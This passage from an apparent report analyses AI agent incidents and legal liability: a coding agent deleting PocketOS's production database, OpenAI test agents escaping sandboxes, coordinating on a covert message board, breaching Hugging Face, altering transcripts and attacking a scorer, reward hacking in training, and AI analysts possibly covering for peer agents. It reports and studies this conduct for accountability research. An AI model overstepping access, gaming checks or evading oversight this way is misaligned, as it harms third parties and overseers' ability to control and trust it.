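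A commercial agent can involve more companies than that. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent took nine seconds and one request to Railway, the cloud provider that stored the data, to erase the database and the backups kept with it. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* describes 30 hours of disruption, but adds that Crane and Railway both later said the data had been restored.

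The agent had been doing routine work on a test version of the system. AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* records that it used an API token, which works like a password between programs, with broad permissions. According to a summary on bubbles.town, the agent had a problem with its credentials, decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, and found the token in a file unrelated to its task. Somebody had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete live data, and Railway did not ask for confirmation.

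If that summary is right, the deletion had at least four but-for causes: the model's decision, the token in the file, the token's excessive permissions and the missing confirmation step. Crane blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors", but his own company presumably had some control over where it kept its tokens. Evidence for each cause would normally be in a different place.

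PocketOS should be able to establish who set the task and who left the token in the file. Cursor is the most likely source for the text its software added to the task and for any rule about when the agent must ask permission. Anthropic could rerun the model and check whether its training had rewarded similar shortcuts. Railway's records should show which token authorised the deletion, and what information about that token's powers the website displayed to the person who created it. A lawyer who obtained a preservation order against only one of these companies might find that the others had deleted their evidence.

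The agent also wrote what Crane called a confession that listed the safety rules it had broken. This list could help an investigator find the prompt that contained those rules and prove that PocketOS or Cursor had tried to prevent such an accident. Like any explanation a model writes afterwards, the confession is much weaker evidence of why the agent broke the rules.

Combining the four sets of records would take some care. If Cursor's clock was ten seconds ahead of Railway's, their combined logs would show the database disappearing before the agent had sent the request. Companies can avoid this by giving each run a number and sending it with every request, so that it appears in the logs of the tool, the model developer and the cloud provider. An investigator can then match the entries without relying on the clocks.

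### Linking an agent to its operator

Crane at least knew which companies to ask. Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom the agent MJ Rathbun attacked, had to appeal publicly for its operator to come forward. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection of cases of AI agent activity on the public internet, includes an October 2026 report of what may have been agents searching historical newspapers across five archives, with a summary that ends "Model and operator unknown." Searching old newspapers is fairly harmless, but if those agents had blackmailed someone, nobody would have known whose logs to request.

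An agent identifier could solve this for operators who cooperate. The furniture firm would register its agent with the software company or an independent registry, which would check the firm's identity and issue a number. The agent's software would also get a secret key and use it to digitally sign every message. When the sales manager received the offer, the supplier's mail program could check the signature with the matching public key to confirm that the message came from that agent and that nobody had altered it.

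The registry could keep the firm's name private and release it only after a serious complaint or a court order, which would protect people who run agents for lawful but sensitive purposes. If the email also included the run number, the investigator would know which of the operator's logs to ask for. If the agent had passed part of its work to another company's agent, the message could include both agents' numbers, so that she could trace the request back to the firm that started it.

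Dishonest operators, however, have a strong incentive not to register. Someone running software such as OpenClaw could remove the code that adds identifiers. Websites and mail services could refuse messages from agents without identifiers, but an agent can pose as a person, and checking that every sender is human would take away much of ordinary people's privacy. A registry that accepted false names would be worse than none, because it would lead investigators to the wrong people.

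A genuine identifier, like a car's number plate, leads to whoever registered the agent, who may not be the person who was controlling it. If a thief had copied the furniture firm's secret key, his messages would look exactly like the firm's. The firm would need its login records and the agent's complete log to show that it had never sent the offer.

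## What did investigators learn when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

Hugging Face shut intruders out of its systems on 13 July 2026 and announced the break-in three days later. OpenAI, one of its customers, asked about its own data, not knowing that the intruders were OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an alert on 19 July led its staff to an outside account where agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. By comparing records, the two companies linked the agents to OpenAI within about a day, but finding out why the agents had broken in was much harder.

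### The warnings from May onwards

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off some of the safeguards that its products have. It relied on sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access, to contain the agents, but the agents could still fetch software packages through an internal server running a program called Artifactory.

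That server had been a weak point for two months. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note on the server that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents began finding such notes, and over time they turned the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access around the same time.

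On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Agents had gained administrator rights over the server on 26 June, but OpenAI didn't discover this until 5 July, after heavy agent activity had caused the server to fail. OpenAI took the server offline, replaced it with a clean one and blocked the weakness it had found. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

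Agents set up a new message board on 8 July. Over the next five days, about 1,200 of them used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or its significance when they dealt with the server in early July. Other employees had seen the board in May and June, so the company had the warning before it restarted the tests, but the warning may not have reached the people with the authority to act on it.

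### Three investigators and six days

OpenAI let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises. On their first visit, which lasted two days, they examined about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps, and by the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and had questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

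The investigators had at first taken "PHASEONE" to be a phase of some project on the message board. On their third visit, they learned from the extra transcripts that it was the name of an agent, one of the main organisers. To check how complete the larger collection was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. METR concluded that the collection covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

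The investigators and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how their reasoning developed, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of ExploitGym contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

These questions left out much of what METR had proposed such investigations should cover. The investigators were not to look into how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident were also out of scope. The warnings in May were excluded too, because the agreed period began on 26 June.

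The investigators also could not query the main model, a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. It also removed some details from the investigators' published report about how it had trained and used the model.

Agents had altered small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The changes METR found were obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

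METR took no payment for the work, but it depends on AI companies for access. It admits that its investigators worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this worry affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission is to METR's credit, but it is also a good argument for having some investigators who can examine a company without being invited.

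### Testing the three origins

An explicit human instruction is the easiest explanation for the break-in to test, and the evidence is strongly against it. Under the task instructions, each agent could use only the specified weakness and would fail if it used another route. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, likewise describes the hack as seemingly done without express human instruction. The agents' chains of thought show that many understood the limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

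But agents also gave each other instructions. On 9 July, the agent that had started the new message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anybody had credentials. Another agent took up the search and found some the next day. The PHASEONE agent that organised much of the work sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to it. An agent that attacked Hugging Face on assignment was following an explicit instruction that no person had written.

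An investigator who follows those instructions back eventually reaches an agent with an ordinary task it couldn't solve. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

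This is strong evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the misconduct, but they may have done so partly by keeping agents busy for longer. OpenAI also found that agents given more time to work were more likely to use the board. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving some agents impossible tasks and little time, and others solvable tasks and plenty of time.

The agents also misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. Within hours of starting the new board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. METR believes they could have passed by submitting these flags. But the agents had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They put enormous effort into defeating this check, which OpenAI hadn't included.

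METR had AI analysts tag the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 were interested in the scorer's code or information about how it worked, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. METR thinks the scorer mattered more, whereas OpenAI's report mainly describes agents trying to find or steal the answers. The two motives are hard to separate, and METR's investigators had no time to check the tags carefully. The difference still matters when judging what OpenAI should have foreseen, because it is easier to predict that agents will look for answers than that they will break into another company to study how they are scored.

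If METR is right, much of the attack would probably not have happened without the paper about ExploitGym. The researchers who wrote it were describing a test to other researchers, and were in much the same position as the novelist whose corrupt builder teaches a purchasing agent about bribes.

The agents may also have learned some of their behaviour earlier, through passive observation in training. OpenAI says it trained the research model while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI erased the old notes when it switched to a clean server on 6 July, but agents built another board within two days by a different method. They can't have copied the idea from notes on the server, so either they had learned it in training or they came up with it again.

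The reasoning of the agent that started the main board fits either explanation. The agent had found its task impossible, noticed other agents using the same server, and realised that it could ask them for help. About 5 per cent of the attackers were running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, so the research model was not the only one to take part, although joining an active message board takes less initiative than starting one.

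One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they obeyed each other so readily. The investigators could not check this because the agreement did not allow them to look into training. OpenAI later examined the training.

### How OpenAI explained it

OpenAI attributes its agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. The company reviewed the reasoning and actions in millions of past training and evaluation runs to find out where the behaviour came from.

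The investigation found that the models had increasingly learned to cheat during training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the training program gave it a high score. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time there. OpenAI says the model received a positive reward in cases like this too, and that such behaviour became more common during one training run.

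OpenAI also confirmed that it trains its models to work together through a dedicated tool. It believes this taught them to collaborate even without the tool. During training, some agents had left notes in shared systems, often as reminders to themselves or to test how a system worked. Other agents found these notes, inferred that they weren't alone, and started using the same systems to communicate. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

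If this account is right, passive observation and rewards both contributed to the behaviour. Like the purchasing department's email about Pavel, an agent's note to itself was not meant as a lesson, but other agents learned from it, and OpenAI's scoring made the behaviour more likely.

OpenAI's evidence makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. The company showed that the behaviour became more common or more serious during training but, as with the goblins, it doesn't report retraining the model without the rewards it suspects. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. This was a sensible precaution, but it also made such an experiment harder.

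No one outside the company has clearly confirmed this part of the account either. METR's investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but CrowdStrike is better known for investigating break-ins than for working out how rewards shape a model.

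After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, using the system prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's Codex product could reduce this tendency to less than 1 per cent of its original level. The Codex prompt encourages models to stay within bounds, but OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result doesn't show how much the prompt's wording mattered.

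The company presents this to reassure its customers, but it also suggests that a simple precaution was available. OpenAI could reply that it wanted to measure what its models could do without restraints. But telling the models to stay inside the sandbox would probably have barely affected an honest attempt at a task.

OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Küsters is more sceptical in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, pointing out that detecting misconduct in one transcript is different from raising a useful alarm across millions of them. OpenAI also made its claim after it knew what to look for. Still, the agents wrote quite openly about their plans, so their reasoning contained plenty for a monitor to find.

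The technical report traces the behaviour to training runs and rewards, but doesn't identify who designed those rewards or who approved the restart on 7 July.

### When a suspect analyses the evidence

The investigators had far too much material to read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They therefore gave most of the work to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

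The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR says the analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and given it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second AI analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because other agents had approved it.

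That was no excuse, since the other agents had no right to approve the change either. The investigators found no sign that the AI analysts had lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol had already worked with other agents on things it knew were forbidden, and METR worried that reading about this might make the model more inclined to cover for them.

A model from another company would at least have had no part in the attack, though OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its transcripts. The investigators could also have asked several models the same question and read the evidence themselves wherever the answers differed. But different models can miss the same things, and the investigators were already struggling to check more than a thousand pages of AI analysis. They think human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but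 that nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available.

The AI analysts' errors affect some conclusions more than others. The number of messages on the board and the names of the models involved are fairly easy to check. Claims about why agents joined the attack depend much more on the analysts' interpretation, and these claims would help most in finding the cause.

### Were the agents "rogue"?

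Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, a report for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, that a model's outputs result from human processes and decisions. They say that calling agents "rogue" or "misaligned" distracts from the people who made them. They treat the incident as a case of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards, and warn that investigators who start with the model's behaviour may build the company's defence for it.

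Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days between 26 May, when an internal team noticed the message board, and 29 July, when OpenAI found a last copy of the model family still running. During that time, OpenAI let a suspicious test run continue and resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server. They also consider it significant that the company fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

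Much of this criticism seems right. An investigator doesn't need to understand a model's weights to ask who approved the restart, what they had been told and why they thought it was safe. These are ordinary questions about negligence, and the company's messages and meeting notes probably contain many of the answers. METR's investigators could not pursue these questions because OpenAI's safeguards and response were outside their remit.

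OpenAI's description of the events as "unexpected" also deserves some scepticism. The company had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent, and some of its staff had known about the message board since May, though the combination may still have surprised its managers.

One detail in Nguyen and colleagues' timeline makes OpenAI's staff look worse than the evidence supports. The entry for 27 June, when the on-call staff decided not to stop the run, mentions the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages. But those are METR's figures for the new message board, which agents started on 8 July. The staff may have seen something much smaller in June. That doesn't excuse the restart, which came after OpenAI had discovered that agents controlled the server.

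The best reply to Nguyen and colleagues is that asking why a model misbehaved can reveal more management decisions. People at OpenAI designed a training task that rewarded an agent for copying a hidden library, and decided to train for persistence and collaboration. An investigator who looked only at alarms, passwords and network controls would miss these choices. They could make managers more to blame, just as a zoo manager who let out a tiger would be more to blame if he had been rewarding it for chasing people.

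The model's behaviour in training is also evidence of what the company could have foreseen. OpenAI found the increase in cheating by reviewing its old records after the attack, so a lawyer could reasonably ask why nobody had been watching for it before.

Better sandboxes may protect outsiders from OpenAI's test agents, but they don't change the rewards that taught those agents to cheat. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model, but METR could not investigate whether the model might have influenced later products indirectly, for example by generating their training data.

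Companies can give both kinds of explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blames incidents involving the company's own models on a failure of operational security as well as on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. Nguyen and colleagues' warning is most useful for investigators who stop once they have found a problem in the model. They should also find out who trained it that way and who gave it the opportunity to do harm.

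### The official inquiries

In the United States, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida have opened inquiries. California's attorney general has served an investigative subpoena, and Florida's has asked a court for a temporary injunction. Nguyen and colleagues listed these inquiries as current on 3 November 2026.

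The subcommittee, chaired by Senator Josh Hawley, held a hearing on 30 September called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Painter (2026) told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems doing (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Painter is METR's president, so METR's investigation, despite its narrow scope, had become part of the evidence available to Congress. A day earlier, Toh (2026) had called on the government to examine systemic failures as a step toward meaningful regulation (*How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*).

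Küsters thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing done before a product reaches the market. That exemption makes some sense for experiments that affect only the company running them, but much less for this one, in which the test agents broke into another company's live systems.

### METR's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, during cybersecurity tests that were all built by one outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

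These cases began when people gave the model false information, so investigators should also look at who set up the connection and who was supposed to check it. They should find out whether Claude noticed evidence that the systems were real and, if so, what it did next.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and both sides can agree to extend it. At OpenAI, METR spent six days on site and examined an 18-day period that left out the warnings in May. At Anthropic, it could check earlier transcripts for similar warnings.

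Anthropic used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in July. In August, while gathering material for METR, its staff found transcripts that the search had missed, which led them to the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no other cases as serious, but this again depends partly on a model checking the conduct of models from its own family.

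As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published the findings of this investigation. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues are separate assessments of Anthropic's risk report.

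## What must be proved in court, and who must open the records?

METR's investigators saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them and could not demand more. A court can order a company to produce its records, but someone must first bring a case and then prove it. How far they must trace the misconduct depends on the kind of case. A victim seeking compensation can sometimes win without knowing how a model came to misbehave, but a prosecutor usually needs evidence of what a particular person intended or knew.

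### What a claimant has to prove

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes the main routes to compensation. In a fault-based claim, such as negligence, the claimant has to identify the standard of care that applied to the defendant and show that the defendant fell short of it and that this caused the damage. In a product liability claim, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

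A claimant in negligence usually doesn't have to trace the bribe all the way back to its source in the training data, such as the salesman's memoir. The court asks what would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. If she claims that the AI laboratory should have tested its model for bribery, she has to show that a reasonable test would probably have revealed the habit and that the laboratory would then have corrected it. She also has to show that the laboratory could have foreseen this kind of harm.

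If somebody at the furniture firm told the agent to offer private fees, the claimant can sue over a deliberate wrong. Employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work, so she may not even need to know which employee wrote the instruction. Running the negotiation with and without the instruction should show whether it made a difference.

If the head of purchasing wrote only "whatever it takes", the dispute is about what a careful firm would have done. The claimant could say that a careful firm would have required a colleague to approve any unusual payment. The firm's best reply is that the colleague would have approved the payment without reading the request, but proving this would embarrass the firm.

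If the agent learned about fees from novels or old emails, the claimant would do better to sue the laboratory for poor testing, or the firm for giving the agent the whole mailbox, than to sue the writers.

The sales manager might still lose, because a bribe that nobody accepted may have caused no loss. Even if the supplier suspended the sales manager during an inquiry, the missing wages would be pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or damage to property. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for that in negligence, so they might never consider what caused the bribe.

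American product liability cases often turn on whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a victim may be unable to prove this for a complex AI system. The proof is easier when the alternative is a change to the system's instructions. For example, OpenAI's Codex prompt and software nearly eliminated a model's tendency to attack outside systems, so a claimant's lawyer could present them as an alternative design.

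### When either cause would have been enough

The but-for test fails when two causes would each have produced the harm alone, as the memoirs and the emails might have done. In the standard law school example, two careless people each start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither person's carelessness was a but-for cause. American courts generally hold both people liable anyway. Some ask whether each fire was a "substantial factor" in the damage, and others count each sufficient cause as a cause.

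Under this approach, the laboratory and the furniture firm couldn't each escape liability by blaming the other. But the claimant would have to show that each source was sufficient on its own. She could cheaply test the memoirs alone by cutting the agent off from the mailbox. To test the emails alone, she would need a model trained without the memoirs, which would be expensive.

Courts have disagreed about liability when one of the fires was nobody's fault. This matters for AI because nobody is at fault for most training text. Suppose the firm was careless with its mailbox, but the laboratory had good reasons to include the memoirs and had tested its model properly. Some courts would hold the firm liable, while others might excuse it because the harm would have happened anyway through nobody's fault.

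The ten thousand web pages that treat kickbacks as normal raise a different problem, because no single page was enough to cause the misconduct. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence US courts, counts each contribution as a cause if the contributions together were enough, but would not hold anyone liable for a trivial one. Whoever wrote one page would therefore not be liable, even if he had been careless.

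### What a prosecutor has to add

A prosecutor must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, including the state of mind the offence requires, which may be intention, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Bribery, for example, generally requires an intention to influence somebody improperly.

An explicit order to offer private fees is strong evidence of that intention if the prosecutor can prove who wrote it. An instruction to do "whatever it takes" is weak evidence, but later messages could strengthen the case. If the agent reported that it had offered another supplier a fee and the head of purchasing answered "good, keep going", the prosecutor could rely on her answer and depend much less on the original instruction.

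Someone who only observed a model's behaviour will rarely be convicted of bribery. A laboratory manager might have read a test report showing that the model sometimes offered bribes, but knowing this is very different from wanting it to bribe this sales manager. The report would be more useful to a prosecutor if the offence required only recklessness.

Evidence of a person's state of mind comes mainly from messages and witnesses, so a prosecutor can find it without understanding the model's weights. But courts also infer people's intent from their actions. A buyer who personally offers 4,000 euros in return for a discount can hardly deny that she meant to. If an AI agent makes the offer, the court can infer much less about her intent.

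### Bathaee's argument

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) argues that opaque AI can defeat legal tests for both intent and causation. Courts can cross-examine people and read their emails to learn why they acted, but they can't learn an opaque program's reasons this way. Its creators and users may also be unable to predict its decisions, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what they intended.

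He sorts tests of intent into three groups. Some concern whether a person intended a forbidden effect. In a market manipulation case, for example, a trader might not have known which trades her program would make. Others concern the reasons for a decision, which nobody may be able to extract from the program. The third group requires the claimant to show intent before the case can go further. American constitutional claims of discrimination can work this way, so a public body might avoid a challenge because it used a program that nobody understood.

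Bathaee sees similar trouble with causation. Negligence law limits liability to harm that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen, and he argues that a claimant can't prove foreseeability if the developers couldn't predict the program's effects. Other rules require a minimum connection between the wrong and the injury. Someone challenging a federal agency's program might be unable to show that it gave improper weight to a piece of information, and so unable to show that this injured her.

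Bathaee's argument about foreseeability seems too strong. Courts ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, and he quotes a legal textbook to this effect in a footnote. The laboratory only had to foresee that an agent trained to get low prices might use improper means, not that there would be a 4,000-euro fee for steel tubing. Research on reward hacking has made such behavior easier to foresee since he wrote.

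This reply can also go too far, because if the kind of harm is defined as "an AI system does something wrong", every harm it causes is foreseeable. Judges will have to choose a sensible level of detail for describing the harm, and they may disagree with each other. Foresight can also be a matter of degree, as it was for the lay people in Carro and Lagnado's experiment.

Bathaee's argument is stronger when a rule depends on the actual reasons for a decision. Replaying a decision can show that a factor changed the outcome, as Collier's test did at St George's, but not that anybody adopted the program in order to discriminate. A model's written reasoning may help more than anything available to Bathaee in 2018, but it often omits factors that influenced the model's output.

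Bathaee himself proposes a sliding scale. When AI only assists a person, courts should focus on what that person intended or could have foreseen. When it acts autonomously, he would lower the burden of proof and give more weight to poor design, weak constraints and careless monitoring. Apart from the lower burden of proof, a good negligence lawyer would already argue the purchasing case in much the same way.

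Fernández Llorca and colleagues, most of whom work at the European Commission's research centre, examined how hard it would be to prove fault or a defect even if the defendant cooperated. They imagined accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools, in which the victim's expert receives the documentation, training data and logs. They concluded that the expert would still face serious difficulties, and that lawmakers should ease the burden of proof.

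### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU has done so for defective products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and governments have until 9 December to put it into national law. Germany's bill was still going through parliament in June 2026, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026). The 1985 rules still cover products sold earlier. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one, so a major update could bring an older AI agent under the new rules.

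AI systems count as products under the directive, whether people install them or use them online. The directive still wouldn't help with the bribe. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of data that they don't use for work at all. Pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not enough. PocketOS couldn't have used the directive to claim for its deleted database either.

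Suppose the software company also sells a version of its agent to households. A retired teacher asks the agent for a cheap patio heater. The agent finds one that the manufacturer has recalled as a fire risk, tells her that it has passed every safety check, and orders it. The heater burns her hand.

She first has to present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the agent's message and the recall notice. The court must then order the software company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company can ask for her evidence too. To protect trade secrets, the judge can limit who sees a document or attends a hearing.

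The judge can also require the company to present its evidence in a form that people can understand. According to the directive's introduction, this can include new documents that the defendant creates by compiling or classifying the evidence it already has. A table of how often training rewarded the agent for hiding a product's faults would probably qualify, but retraining the model without some of its data probably wouldn't, because that would be a new experiment.

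These disclosure rules apply only between the two sides in the case, and national law decides what outsiders must produce. If the AI laboratory has the training records, the teacher may therefore do better to sue it as well, as the manufacturer of a defective component.

She normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but judges must make some presumptions in her favour. They must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. Leaving out legally required logging could be such a breach. Once she has established a defect, judges must presume that it caused her injury if defects like this typically cause such injuries.

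The presumption that matters most for opaque systems applies even when the company has disclosed everything it should. If the teacher would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, she only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The European Parliament and Council give the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of such difficulty. She has to argue that proof would be excessively difficult, but she can do this without explaining the system.

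She might use an experiment. Suppose her expert repeats the request 200 times and the agent hides the recall in 12 runs. The expert then repeats the test with an added instruction to report any recall, and the agent hides it in 3. If the instruction never causes a concealment, it prevents 9 out of every 12, or 75 per cent. That might not satisfy a court that demands near certainty, but it is evidence that the lack of such an instruction was a likely cause. With so few concealments, the true figure could be much lower, so she would want more runs.

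### How the company can answer

The software company can rebut every presumption. It might first argue that proof is not excessively difficult, because the teacher's expert has just run a cheap and informative experiment. Better evidence that the defect was a likely cause can therefore weaken her argument that she needs the presumption. She could reply that the experiment shows what the agent tends to do, but not why it lied to her on that day.

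The company could also produce a log showing that the agent had warned her about the recall, or evidence that she burned herself by knocking the heater over. It would gain little by saying that nobody knows why the agent lied. Opacity normally makes it harder for the claimant to prove her case. Once a judge has presumed a defect, opacity also hinders the company, which now needs evidence for its own explanation.

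Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They can't do this if the defect came from software they still control, including machine-learning software. So if the agent had learned from other customers' conversations to play down safety problems, the company would probably still be liable. The European Parliament and Council say that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

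A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible while the product was under its control, though member states can restrict this defence. What the manufacturer itself knew does not matter. The manufacturer must prove that the defect was undiscoverable, and a defect can be easy to discover but hard to explain. For example, if the agent hides recalls in 6 per cent of purchases, 100 independent test purchases have a 99.8 per cent chance of revealing the problem at least once.

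The directive also affects how far the teacher has to trace the misconduct. If an outsider had planted an instruction on a shopping site for the agent to hide the recall, the outsider's part would not reduce the company's liability, provided the agent was defective, for example because it was too easy to manipulate. If the teacher had told the agent to ignore recalls, the court could reduce her compensation because of her own fault.

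The novelists and court reporters whose work trained the model are not liable, because information is not a product. Volunteers who share free software outside any business are also exempt, but a company that builds their software into its product is liable for defects in that software. Anyone who substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it is also treated as a manufacturer.

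If the software company and the laboratory are both liable, the teacher can recover the full amount from either. The two can then argue over who should bear the cost. They have the training records and the experts, so they are much better placed than she is to work out whose mistake it was.

### The rules that Europe withdrew

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. According to the Council of the EU, it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims about AI. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed a link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did. This would have directly addressed the difficulty of connecting a careless choice in training to particular misconduct.

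The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament that national governments had been very reluctant and that no agreement was in sight. He argued that the AI Act and the new product rules already covered some of what the proposal was meant to address.

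Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members want a new liability law, while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, considers the AI Act a full rulebook. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate it, points out that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. He seems to be right about the gap. Someone who loses money because of a purchasing agent's bribe gets no help from either law in proving the case, and has to rely on the ordinary rules of whichever country hears it.

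### Logs and incident reports

Under the AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, including these logging duties, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

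A purchasing agent for steel tubing is probably not high-risk, so nobody would have to keep its logs under these rules even after 2027. Six months is also short compared with the three years that victims have to sue under the product liability directive, counted from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. The company might lawfully have deleted the records by the time a victim sues, unless someone had asked a court to preserve them.

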